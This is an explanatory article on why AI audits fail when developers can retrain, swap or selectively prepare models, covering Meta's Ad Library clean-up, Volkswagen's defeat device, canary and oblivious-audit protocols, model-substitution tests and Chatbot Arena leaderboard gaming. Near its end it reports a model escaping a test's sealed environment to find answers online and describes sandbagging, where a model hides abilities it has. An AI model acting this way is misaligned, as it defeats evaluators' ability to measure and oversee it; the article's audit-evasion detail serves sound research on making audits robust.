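# Auditing AI systems when developers can retrain models to pass the audit

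## What does an AI audit test, and what can the developer change before it?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone outside the company that made it. The auditor may act for a regulator, a court, a customer or the public, and checks whether the system meets a legal rule or a safety standard, or whether the company's claims about it are true. The developer, meaning the company that trains or runs the system, normally controls it before, during and after the test, and can change it at any point.

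Meta used that kind of control in Japan in 2024. Japanese regulators were worried about a flood of scam advertisements on its platforms Facebook and Instagram, some of them fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to check every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that the regulators were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, the staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams in the library. They then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious advertisements that came up. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the campaign. A prominent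 legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks.

Meta later used the method in other countries. Its staff built keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", according to the fuller text of the Reuters report in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). A Meta spokesman replied that this was not misleading because the staff removed the advertisements from the platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair reply about the advertisements the searches found. But the regulators were using the searches to judge the scams they had not searched for, and once Meta had cleaned up by keyword, they could learn very little about those from the results. The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), put the number of scam advertisements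 on the two platforms in the millions, with billions of views in the European Union. That finding is provisional and concerns Meta's risk assessments and safeguards, not the Ad Library searches.

In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) treat the Ad Library episode as an example of how audits fail. The company could see the auditor's questions, so it could fix only the problems those questions would reveal. The Ad Library is only a database, and a developer can change much more in an AI model.

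### The parts of a deployed system

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. During training, the developer's software runs through many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the responses improve. Retraining is any further training that changes the weights. It includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of examples, and unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or the influence of particular data.

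Users rarely interact with a model's weights alone. The developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes to the model along with the user's message. An output filter, a separate program, checks each answer and can block it before the user sees it. If a chatbot has been giving out instructions for making a poison, the developer can retrain the model, add a line to the system prompt, or set the filter to catch such answers. The user may see the same refusal in each case. But changing the prompt or filter leaves the weights as they were, so the old behaviour can return as soon as someone removes the change.

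Developers can also change many parts of an AI system other than the model's weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list the rules that route a request to one of several models, the sources the system searches, the tools it may use, its memory of past conversations and its settings for individual users. Changing any of these can alter the risk while the weights stay the same, a problem they call configuration drift. Even a change in routing that applies only to some users or at certain times of day may alter the risk.

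*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show that a fault can lie outside a model's weights. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have tampered with the fine-tuning data, or the model's developer may have issued an update, and either would change the weights. The cause could equally be a false entry in the documents the assistant consults, a malicious instruction in its input, or a weak check on the tool that executes trades. An investigator with only the weights would miss these last three causes.

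### Three kinds of audit

A behaviour audit tests how a model responds to a set of cases. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring decisions. One common measure is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get the favourable outcome. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of the two groups that the model approves, the gap is *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the model passes when the size of *d* is at most a tolerance ε that the auditor sets. A hiring tool that approves 60 of 100 men and 52 of 100 women has a gap of 0.08, and fails if the tolerance is 0.05. The result depends only on the answers the auditor receives for the chosen cases.

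A capability audit tests what a model can do. An auditor might spend three weeks trying to get a model to help with a new kind of cyberattack. If the model produces a working attack, the auditor knows it has the ability. If it doesn't, the auditor learns less, because the model may lack the ability, a filter may have blocked the attempt, or the auditor may not have found the right approach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that safeguards on the public version can hide the upper limit of what a model can do. Evaluators therefore benefit from versions without the filters or the training to refuse.

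A provenance audit tests which data or earlier model a model was made from. For example, a company might suspect that a rival built its "new" model by retraining the company's own. Investigators can compare the two models' weights or look for traits that a derived model tends to inherit. Retraining can change a model's behaviour, and so the correct result of a behaviour audit. It cannot change where the model came from, though it can make the origin harder to show.

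### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the usual vocabulary for access, which comes from software testing, to AI. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including the weights, and retrain it as a test. The paper also describes an arrangement that lets an auditor run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them, which partly addresses the developer's worry about theft. Separately, an auditor may have what the paper calls outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's internal tests.

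When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box. That had changed only a little by December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access. Black-box auditors cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it, so when they see a refusal, they may not know whether the filter or the model produced it.

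Deeper access helps with that problem, but even an auditor who has all of a model's weights depends on the developer to have handed over the right model. The auditor also learns nothing directly about the weights the model had a month earlier.

### When the developer can act

The developer can do different things at different stages of an audit. The order below fits a test before release. When the system is already on the market, as Facebook was in Japan, release comes before notice of the audit, and people have already used the version that the auditor wants to examine.

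| Stage | What happens | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer learns that an audit is coming | Delete records of earlier versions and tests |
| Preparation | The two sides agree on access, dates and scope | Retrain the model, or pick a different one to submit |
| Test | The auditor sends inputs or inspects the model | Answer the auditor differently from users |
| Release | The public starts using the system | Retrain again, or change the prompt and filters |
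| Later dispute | Someone claims that the system caused harm | Delete or overwrite the version in question |

The time available for testing varies widely. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators had no access before release, while others had more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A short window leaves little time to check whether the system being tested is the one users will get.

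To answer the auditor differently from users, a developer has to recognise the auditor. Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met American limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the official test. The U.S. Department of Justice described the method in *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017). Regulators ran cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of driving. When the software detected that pattern, the car ran in a mode that met the limits. On the road, it switched to a mode that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, but Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months telling regulators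 that it had innocent technical causes.

The laboratory emissions readings for Volkswagen's cars were accurate only under laboratory conditions. AI auditors face much the same difficulty because, as Godinot and colleagues note, regulators usually declare their audits or are easy to detect. The auditors are worse off in one respect, since anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its emissions on the road, whereas many AI models run on the developer's computers and outsiders can compare only their answers.

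A developer doesn't need to disguise anything to submit a different model. Large developers have many versions at any one time, including unfinished ones, previews for business partners, special versions for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the best-behaved version and misses a riskier one. The finding would be true of the version examined, and the developer need not have meant to mislead anyone. In the lightest kind of audit they describe, which takes a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, the auditor accepts most of what the company states. They expect the auditor to verify that the tested and deployed systems match only at the next level, which takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more.

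Retraining is harder to judge, because developers routinely do it for good reasons. A developer that has learned of a bias may retrain the model until the bias is gone, or only until the model does well on the auditor's cases, which is close to what Meta did with its keyword searches. Either way, every answer the auditor receives comes from the real model, so the auditor can tell which has happened only by testing cases the developer did not foresee.

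Developers can delete the records an auditor would need to compare a system with its past, such as earlier versions of the weights, training data, conversation logs and internal test results. Volkswagen's convictions included obstruction of justice for destroying documents about its scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's sentencing announcement. Spoliation is the legal term for the loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. With AI systems, some evidence is lost because no one saves it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that developers rarely store the exact text a model was processing when it produced an answer, or the state of its internal calculations.

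### The model as it was, as it is and as it will be

An auditor may want to know how a model behaved on some past date, how it behaves now, or how it will behave once people rely on it. A rejected job applicant who sues over a decision made in March needs to know how the model behaved in March. A regulator checking compliance today wants to know how the model behaves now, and one deciding whether to allow a release cares mostly about how it will behave afterward. Auditors can test only a model they have access to. If they test the current one, the results apply to the past or the future only to the extent that the system has stayed, or will stay, the same.

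AI systems often change during or after an audit. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, and want each one to lapse automatically once the conditions it rests on no longer hold. Changes can also obscure what happened in the past. Meta made searches of its Ad Library show only active advertisements by default, so scams it had already blocked dropped out of the results. A regulator could get a fair answer about the advertisements running that day and still not know how many people had seen scams the month before.

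A good-faith repair can also erase evidence of a fault. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers fixed them before release, which is the purpose of such tests. Little is lost if the faulty version then disappears, provided the developer had not already used it internally. After release, however, people have used the faulty version, and it may have harmed some of them. Retraining at that point lets the regulator find that the current model is sound, but it may destroy the only means of finding out what happened to those people.

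The developer's good faith does not change this, and outsiders often cannot judge it. In 2014 Volkswagen sent out a software update and told regulators it would improve durability and emissions, but the update made the cars better at recognising when they were being tested.

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial case, suppose the developer traces the fault to bad training data and retrains the model within a week, as any responsible company would. A month later, a regulator with black-box access asks the assistant for advice and gets sound answers. The regulator can save those answers with the time and version number, but they come from the repaired model. Unless someone kept a snapshot (a fixed copy of the whole system from the day of the transaction), the client who lost money may have a transcript of the bad advice but no way to run the model that gave it.

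## How can a developer pass a behaviour audit without fixing the model, and what catches it?

A developer can pass a behaviour audit without changing the model by giving the auditor a few false answers. The hiring tool described earlier approved 60 of 100 men and 52 of 100 women, a demographic parity gap of 0.08 against a tolerance of 0.05. If the developer reports three of the rejected women as approved, the auditor measures a gap of 0.05 and the tool passes, but it still rejects those women outside the audit.

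### How few answers it takes

Godinot and colleagues worked out the general rule. Let *d* be the true gap on the auditor's questions, ε the tolerance, and *s* the number of people in the smaller of the two groups. To pass, the developer must change at least

*m* = (|*d*| − ε) × *s*

answers, rounded up. In an audit of 400 questions split evenly between the groups, hiding a gap of 0.01 above the tolerance takes two changed answers. If the smaller group supplies only 40 of the 400 questions, one is enough, because each answer then moves that group's approval rate by 2.5 percentage points.

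Changing two answers is enough only for a model whose gap is just over the limit. For a model with a gap of 0.25, the developer would have to change 40. With 200 people in each group, chance differences in who is sampled can shift the measured gap by nearly 0.1 in either direction, so an audit of this size cannot reliably tell a gap of 0.06 from one of 0.05 even if the developer changes no answers.

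An auditor can look for changed answers by planting canaries, which are questions whose honest answers the auditor already knows. If the developer changes the answer to a canary, the auditor notices. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching the developer as

P = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

where *n* is the number of questions in the audit, *m* is the number of answers the developer changes, *k* is the number of canaries, and *q* is the probability that a canary looks to the developer like any other question. The fraction *m*/*n* is the chance that a given canary is among the changed answers. The bracket is then the chance that one canary reveals nothing, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that none of them does.

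With 400 questions and 20 canaries that the developer cannot recognise (*q* = 1), the auditor has about a 10% chance of detection if two answers have changed and an 88% chance if 40 have. Adding canaries helps slowly when few answers have changed. With two changed answers, even 100 canaries raise the chance only to about 40%.

Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers by paying people to label the cases, or by submitting the cases to the company's public service before the audit. A mismatch with the public service is much better evidence of cheating, because a mismatch with a paid labeller may only mean that the model made a mistake.

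### Holding a company to its answers

A developer could also answer every question truthfully and then switch to another model after the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask whether an auditor could choose questions that would make such a switch pointless. They assume that the new model must still give the old answers to the audited questions, since the auditor could ask them again, and that the auditor knows the general type of model the developer uses.

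Choosing questions carefully can work very well for a simple type of model. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above some cutoff between 300 and 850. The auditor asks about a score in the middle, then about one in the middle of whichever half remains, and after ten questions knows the cutoff exactly. The lender cannot then move the cutoff without contradicting an answer it has already given. If the auditor had chosen applicants at random, the lender could have moved the cutoff within a range of scores the auditor never asked about.

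Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof to within ε if every model of the known type that agrees with all the audited answers has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. They also describe a way to choose questions that needs as few in the worst case as any deterministic method can. At each step the auditor lists all the models that fit the answers so far, and picks the question that would leave the fewest still to ask if the answer were as unhelpful as possible. The audit stops when no two models on the list have gaps more than 2ε apart, and the auditor reports the midpoint between the largest and smallest gaps. Working out the best question is computationally intractable, so they also supply a randomised method that comes close.

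The trouble is that modern models are not much like a cutoff. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered models flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers whatever. With such a model, the answer about one applicant tells the auditor nothing about the next. The gap can lie anywhere from −1, when the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, to +1, when it does the reverse, which is a range of 2. If the audit covers a fraction *f*₁ of one group and *f*₀ of the other, the models that still fit the answers span a range of

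2 − (*f*₁ + *f*₀).

Asking the model about a tenth of the people in each group narrows the range from a width of 2 to 1.8. Only the number of people picked from each group matters, so carefully chosen questions do no better than random ones (the "No need to aim" theorem). A weaker version of the result holds for models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers and stay accurate elsewhere, as many large models can.

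They also tested four kinds of model, with 500 different settings, on three datasets. Linear models left a company little room to manipulate the audit on the larger datasets, while the most flexible models left nearly the whole range open on two of the three. So a regulator could still get a binding audit of a lender if it could confirm that the lender used a simple scoring rule.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company can always widen the gap between two groups' approval rates after an audit. Let *N* be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, *B* the number of questions the auditor can ask, and *s* the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the questions, the company can widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*. For example, if each group has 1,000 people and the model approves half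 of each, the company could reverse 1,000 decisions to widen the gap. If the auditor asks 400 questions, the company can still widen the gap by at least 0.6. To prevent any widening, the auditor would need to ask 1,000 questions, enough to cover half the population.

That worst case assumes a company that can set each decision separately and wants the widest possible gap. Few lenders want that, and most also care whether borrowers repay. When Verma and colleagues ran the exercise with ordinary types of model, the company could widen the gap less than the theory allowed, and larger audits limited it further but still left some room. Random sampling is still useful for measuring the gap on the day of the audit, but the measurement does little to constrain a flexible model afterwards.

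*Active Fairness Auditing* handles two groups, and an auditor who asks enough questions may reconstruct much of the company's model, which the company may regard as a trade secret. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes questions that each contain one person from every protected group, so the auditor learns about the differences between groups without rebuilding the model.

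### Knowing the right answers

An auditor who has independent evidence of the right answers can check the developer's answers against it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect cases with known outcomes, then test whether approval rates are similar enough across groups and whether the answers are accurate enough to have come from a competent model. A developer that changes answers to equalise the rates will usually make some of them wrong. If the errors exceed a threshold, the auditor concludes that someone has tampered with the answers.

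The auditor has to keep these cases private. If the developer knows the labelled cases and the threshold, it can always find a set of answers that passes both tests. Such a set must exist, because otherwise the auditor could have declared any competent model unfair without holding an audit. This is a weakness of audits that use a well-known public dataset, which any developer can download.

Privacy alone is not enough, because the method works only if the right answers differ between groups. The auditor detects manipulation by checking whether equal answers are less accurate than they should be. If men and women in the auditor's data repay their loans at the same rate, a developer that equalises its approvals may be making them more accurate, and the auditor has nothing to detect. In the mathematical model, the probability of detection falls to zero when the auditor's labels show no gap between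 groups.

Another problem is the assumption that an honest developer's model always meets the accuracy threshold. A developer that lost some accuracy by equalising its approval rates for everybody could give the auditor exactly the same answers as one that equalised them only for the auditor, and both would get the same test result.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used census records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities to measure how much unfairness a developer could hide without crossing the auditor's threshold. A developer could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When they increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the amount a developer could hide fell to zero on the task of telling whether a celebrity was smiling. That task is easy, so all competent models give nearly the same answers and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other settings,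 including predicting whether someone had a job, a developer could still hide some unfairness however large the audit grew. Hiring and lending seem more like the employment task, since nobody can predict with much confidence who will do a job well.

### Hiding the questions

The Ad Library episode depended on Meta knowing the regulators' searches. In 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a four-step protocol, called an oblivious audit, that keeps the developer from learning which questions count toward the result.

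1. The developer and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 job applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until the set is representative.
2. The developer runs its model on all 2,000 applications and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short code computed from the table, which commits it to those answers without revealing them.
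3. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random, adds some canaries, and fetches the answers by a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. For each one it sends an encrypted request. The developer's computer combines the request with the entire table and sends back a result that only the auditor can decrypt. Because the calculation uses every entry in the table, the developer cannot tell which one the auditor wanted.
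4. The auditor calculates the gap from the answers it fetched and compares it with the tolerance.

The auditor sees no more of the model's answers than in an ordinary audit, which should make the protocol easier for developers to accept. The developer can no longer correct just the 400 answers that matter. It has to make the whole table look fair, with some margin to spare, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full table.

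The main theorem gives the number of changes that is enough for the developer to pass with probability 1 − δ:

*m* = (|*d*| − ε + γ) × *S*, with γ = √(2 ln(4/δ)/*s*).

Here *d* is the gap across the candidate set, *S* is the size of the smaller group in that set, *s* is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's sample, and γ is the safety margin. For a 95% chance of passing with 200 people from each group in the sample, γ is about 0.21. That is larger than most tolerances, so a developer facing a tolerance of 0.05 cannot achieve the full margin, and the best it can do is remove the gap entirely. If the gap was 0.06 and the two groups are equal in size, removing it takes 60 changes in the table of 2,000, compared with two in an ordinary audit of 400. With 20 unrecognised canaries, the chance of detection rises from about 10% to 46%.

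The gain comes from the margin. A bigger candidate set forces the developer to change more answers but not a larger share of them, and the chance that a canary exposes the developer depends on that share. The theorem also gives the number of changes that makes a pass likely, not the minimum the developer must make. A developer willing to risk failing could change fewer answers, which would weaken the protection. How well the protocol works therefore depends partly on the consequences of failing.

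In experiments on three datasets, Godinot and colleagues simulated a developer trying to hide half of its gap. The oblivious audit raised the chance of catching the developer in all seven settings, and often roughly doubled it. On COMPAS, a dataset of whether Florida defendants were arrested again, with race as the protected trait, the audit with 50 canaries caught the developer 90% of the time instead of 68%. On records of credit card customers, with gender as the trait, the rate rose from 20% to 36%. On a collection of social media posts where the smaller language group was only 8% of the set, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, which is close to no protection. Both the gap and the group were small there, so the developer had to change only 26 of 36,450 answers.

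The cryptography requires little computation or data transfer. Fetching one answer from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a thousandth of a second and 8 kibibytes of data. At that rate, the largest audit in the experiments, with 18,225 questions, would take about 20 seconds after the initial set-up. With an 8-gibibyte table, each answer takes 3.6 seconds. Running the model on the whole candidate set, which in the experiments was twice the size of the audit, is likely to require more computation than the cryptography.

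### Choosing among equally accurate models

Canaries and hidden questions can expose a developer that changes its model's answers, but a developer may be able to get the answers it wants from a real model. Many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when someone with an interest in the outcome exploits this disagreement. It distinguishes hard manipulation, which means editing a trained model directly, from soft manipulation, which means training many reasonable models and keeping the most convenient one.

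They tried hard and soft manipulation on four standard datasets, requiring the chosen model's overall error to stay within 1% of the best model's. With hard manipulation, they could reverse the decision for every individual they tested except one. Soft manipulation worked for fewer people. The table gives the percentage of people for whom at least one acceptable model reversed the decision.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Error within 1% | Error within 1%, plus other checks | Error within 5% |
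|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Whether a credit applicant will repay | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will be arrested again | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit | Whether a borrower is a good risk | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

Any one of these people's decisions could be reversed by choosing a different model, but no single model would reverse them all. The German figures are high partly because the dataset has only 1,000 people, so models trained on it vary a lot. The other checks included further measures of accuracy and the impact ratio that New York City's hiring audits must report, which is the approval rate of the least-favoured group divided by that of the most-favoured. Passing a fairness audit is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't pick its model to produce a particular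 decision about a particular applicant.

Overall estimates can shift too. Chou and colleagues used records of 17,910 days of fire in California to estimate how much climate change had contributed to extreme wildfire growth. The measure is 1 − *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₀ is the probability of extreme growth in today's climate and *p*₁ is the probability in a pre-industrial one. The model a disinterested analyst would have picked gave 0.32, attributing about a third of the risk to climate change. Equally accurate models gave estimates from −0.11 to 0.48. A negative value would mean that climate change had made such fires less likely. The other checks narrowed the range to between 0.01 and 0.32. Direct edits produced figures as absurd as −15.3.

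A lawsuit would usually concern a single fire, where acceptable models can differ even more. On 69% of the days of extreme growth, some acceptable model put the figure for that day above 0.5, where a court might find climate change more likely than not responsible. On 89%, some acceptable model reversed the direction of the effect. An oil company and a town suing it could each present a model that was accurate by the usual standard and truthfully answer every question about it.

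The manipulations an auditor can catch depend on what the developer has to disclose. In Chou and colleagues' analysis, each row of the table below adds to the row above it.

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Black-box testing as well | Passes | Passes |
| Training data and code as well | Caught | Passes |
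| A pre-registered plan as well | Caught | Caught |

The analysis assumes that developers will describe their work vaguely but will not risk an outright lie. An auditor with the training data and code can detect hard manipulation, because repeating the training produces a different model from the one the developer submitted. This check misses soft manipulation, because the disclosed code does produce the chosen model, and the disclosure omits the models that the developer trained and discarded.

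Pre-registration solves that problem. The developer records in advance which models it will try and how it will choose among them, and the auditor later checks that following the plan leads to the submitted model. Drug companies do something similar when they register the planned statistical analysis of a clinical trial. Pre-registration works because the developer commits before knowing which choice will suit it. The plan gives much less assurance if the developer has already run the search in private, which an outsider may find hard to rule out when the developer has held the data for years.

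Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, in fields from insurance to bail decisions. All the fields required some documentation, and in most of them a regulator or court could ask for the data or code. None required pre-registration. Chou and colleagues recommend it for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. For products that change constantly, a plan would soon be out of date, so they recommend that companies keep dated versions instead. A person who disputes a decision can then have it checked against the version of the model that made it.

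### Testing whether the model is the same

Other tests check whether the model answering through an API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model, is the one its seller names. Resellers first made this question pressing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that claimed to sell access to well-known models, and 187 research papers that had used them. They examined three of the services closely. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed an identity check based on the style of their answers. One of Google's Gemini models got about 84% on a set of medical questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

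A failed check is evidence of a swap but does not prove one, and Zhang and colleagues note that it does not establish anyone's intent. They add that an offering that passes in one period may change in the next.

The basic statistical approach is to compare two collections of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) takes one sample from a trusted copy of the model and another from the API, and tests whether the two could have come from the same source. If they did, an answer from the API should resemble one from the trusted copy about as much as two answers from the trusted copy resemble each other. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this requires only text. A related method, the rank-based uniformity test, takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a reference copy of the model for each question. It scores each answer by how likely the reference model was to write it, then records where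 the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank should turn up equally often.

These comparisons are difficult because honest companies running the same model may use different system prompts or temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is). Their answers then differ even though neither has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for this. Its test runs each answer through a trusted copy of the claimed model and measures each word's surprisal, which is higher the less likely the copy was to produce that word. It adds up the surprisal in excess of what is expected under the copy and divides by the standard deviation to get a score *z*. It then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, so that a difference affecting all the answers drops out. The test flags the service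 if more answers still score above 3 than honest variations of the model produce.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest services running two openly available models, and it wrongly flagged any given service at most 7% of the time. When a simulated dishonest service sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, the test used 200 questions and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. The method from *Model Equality Testing* and the rank-based test, both adjusted to tolerate the same honest variations, never detected the main substitute models in the trials when they received 10% of requests.

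Mei and colleagues found that the hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. This is the most relevant case here, because a retrained model is likely to resemble its predecessor. With 200 short answers from one company that supplied the model, the test caught the swap 33% of the time when 10% of requests were diverted to the previous release. When the model's own developer was the supplier and the answers were longer, the test caught the swap at most 7% of the time, even with 400 questions and a quarter of requests diverted. A developer that switched models for every request would leave more evidence, but they did not test a complete switch.

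*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a substitute model is answering. The average estimate was 53% when a different model answered every request and 4% when the service had only changed its temperature slightly, so the method can distinguish a swap from a small temperature change but underestimates the size of the swap. *AgentProv* (2026) looks at which tools a model chooses to use, such as a search engine or a calculator. It told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tested, and the paper warns that tests based on text can wrongly flag an honest provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that tests based only on outputs often hold up poorly against realistic substitution, and that many of the alternatives need access that outside auditors do not have.

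All the comparisons need a trustworthy reference. Mei and colleagues could run the claimed models themselves because the models' weights are public. When only the developer has the weights, the auditor must get the reference from the developer, and so learns only whether the API matches what the developer supplied.

### When the developer retrains the model for everyone

Suppose the hiring company hears in April that it will be audited in May. It retrains its tool until the gap falls below the tolerance, then releases the new version to everyone. Canaries taken from the public service will match, because the public is using the same version. The oblivious protocol will return the model's real answers, which will fit the auditor's private labels if the new version is reasonably accurate. A substitution test will show that the auditor and the applicants are using the same model. These results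 would all be correct, but they would apply only to the model as it was in May.

The company can retrain again in June. If the auditor saved the answers from May, a substitution test may show that the model has changed. But a routine update could produce the same result, so the auditor would have to repeat the audit to learn whether the gap had come back. For this reason, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call one-time audits inherently limited and want continuous auditing. With signed evidence of which version produced each answer, the auditor would at least know when to repeat the audit.

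Continuous auditing covers only the period after it starts. If the tool rejected an applicant in March, before the auditing began, and the applicant sues, the auditor has no answers from March to compare with later ones, and asking the retrained model more questions will not recover them.

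## Can a capability audit be trusted if the developer prepares the model?

A capability audit can establish that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, since a failure may only mean that the auditor has not found the right approach. The best result the auditor gets is therefore a lower bound. If *C* is the model's true success rate and the auditor's different approaches produce rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, then

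*C* ≥ max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ),

apart from luck in the sampling. Another approach can raise the bound but never lower it.

The successes also have to be genuine. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew scrutiny for escaping a test's sealed environment and finding the answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A score obtained that way doesn't show how well the model solves the test's problems.

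*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as recovering a model's true ability, whatever the reason for its poor performance. The cheapest methods are rewording the task, adding examples and allowing more attempts, which require only black-box access. The auditor can also retrain the model on worked examples of the task, but this requires white-box access or a service from the developer that lets the auditor retrain the model without copying it.

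A score obtained after retraining measures what the model can do with a little more training. That is the right thing to measure if the model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads it can train it further. The score may overstate what customers could get from the model if they can reach it only through the developer's service.

### When the developer wants a high score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

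LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, then released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results with a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025). It described Meta's entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer, although Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name. In the published results, this version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, ranks the released model 15th of the 101 it was tracking at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Second place on the leaderboard may have been right for the experimental version, but people choosing a model from the leaderboard could not get that version.

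A developer can also raise its score without customising anything, by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased versions that Meta tested on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 launch, and 16 more on a separate vision leaderboard.

Every score depends partly on which voters and questions a model happens to get. The highest score among several versions of a model is therefore too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Singh and colleagues simulated 20 versions and found a gain of about 50 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 27.

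Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that the researchers had picked that spread arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true of the part of the gain that reflects a better model, provided the developer releases that model.

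Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the leaderboard. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competed there. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer that can discard its lower score still benefits from that noise.

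LMArena's leaderboard policy (2025) now allows only publicly released models. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel before release, LMArena marks the score as provisional until the released model receives 2,000 new votes. Developers can still test unreleased versions and see the results privately.

### When the developer wants a low score

Developers have an incentive to make a model's dangerous abilities look weaker than they are. A developer whose model is good at cyberattacks, for example, may have to add safeguards or delay the release. Training can conceal an ability that a model still has, and researchers call the resulting underperformance sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues note that it can also happen by accident, when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only hides it.

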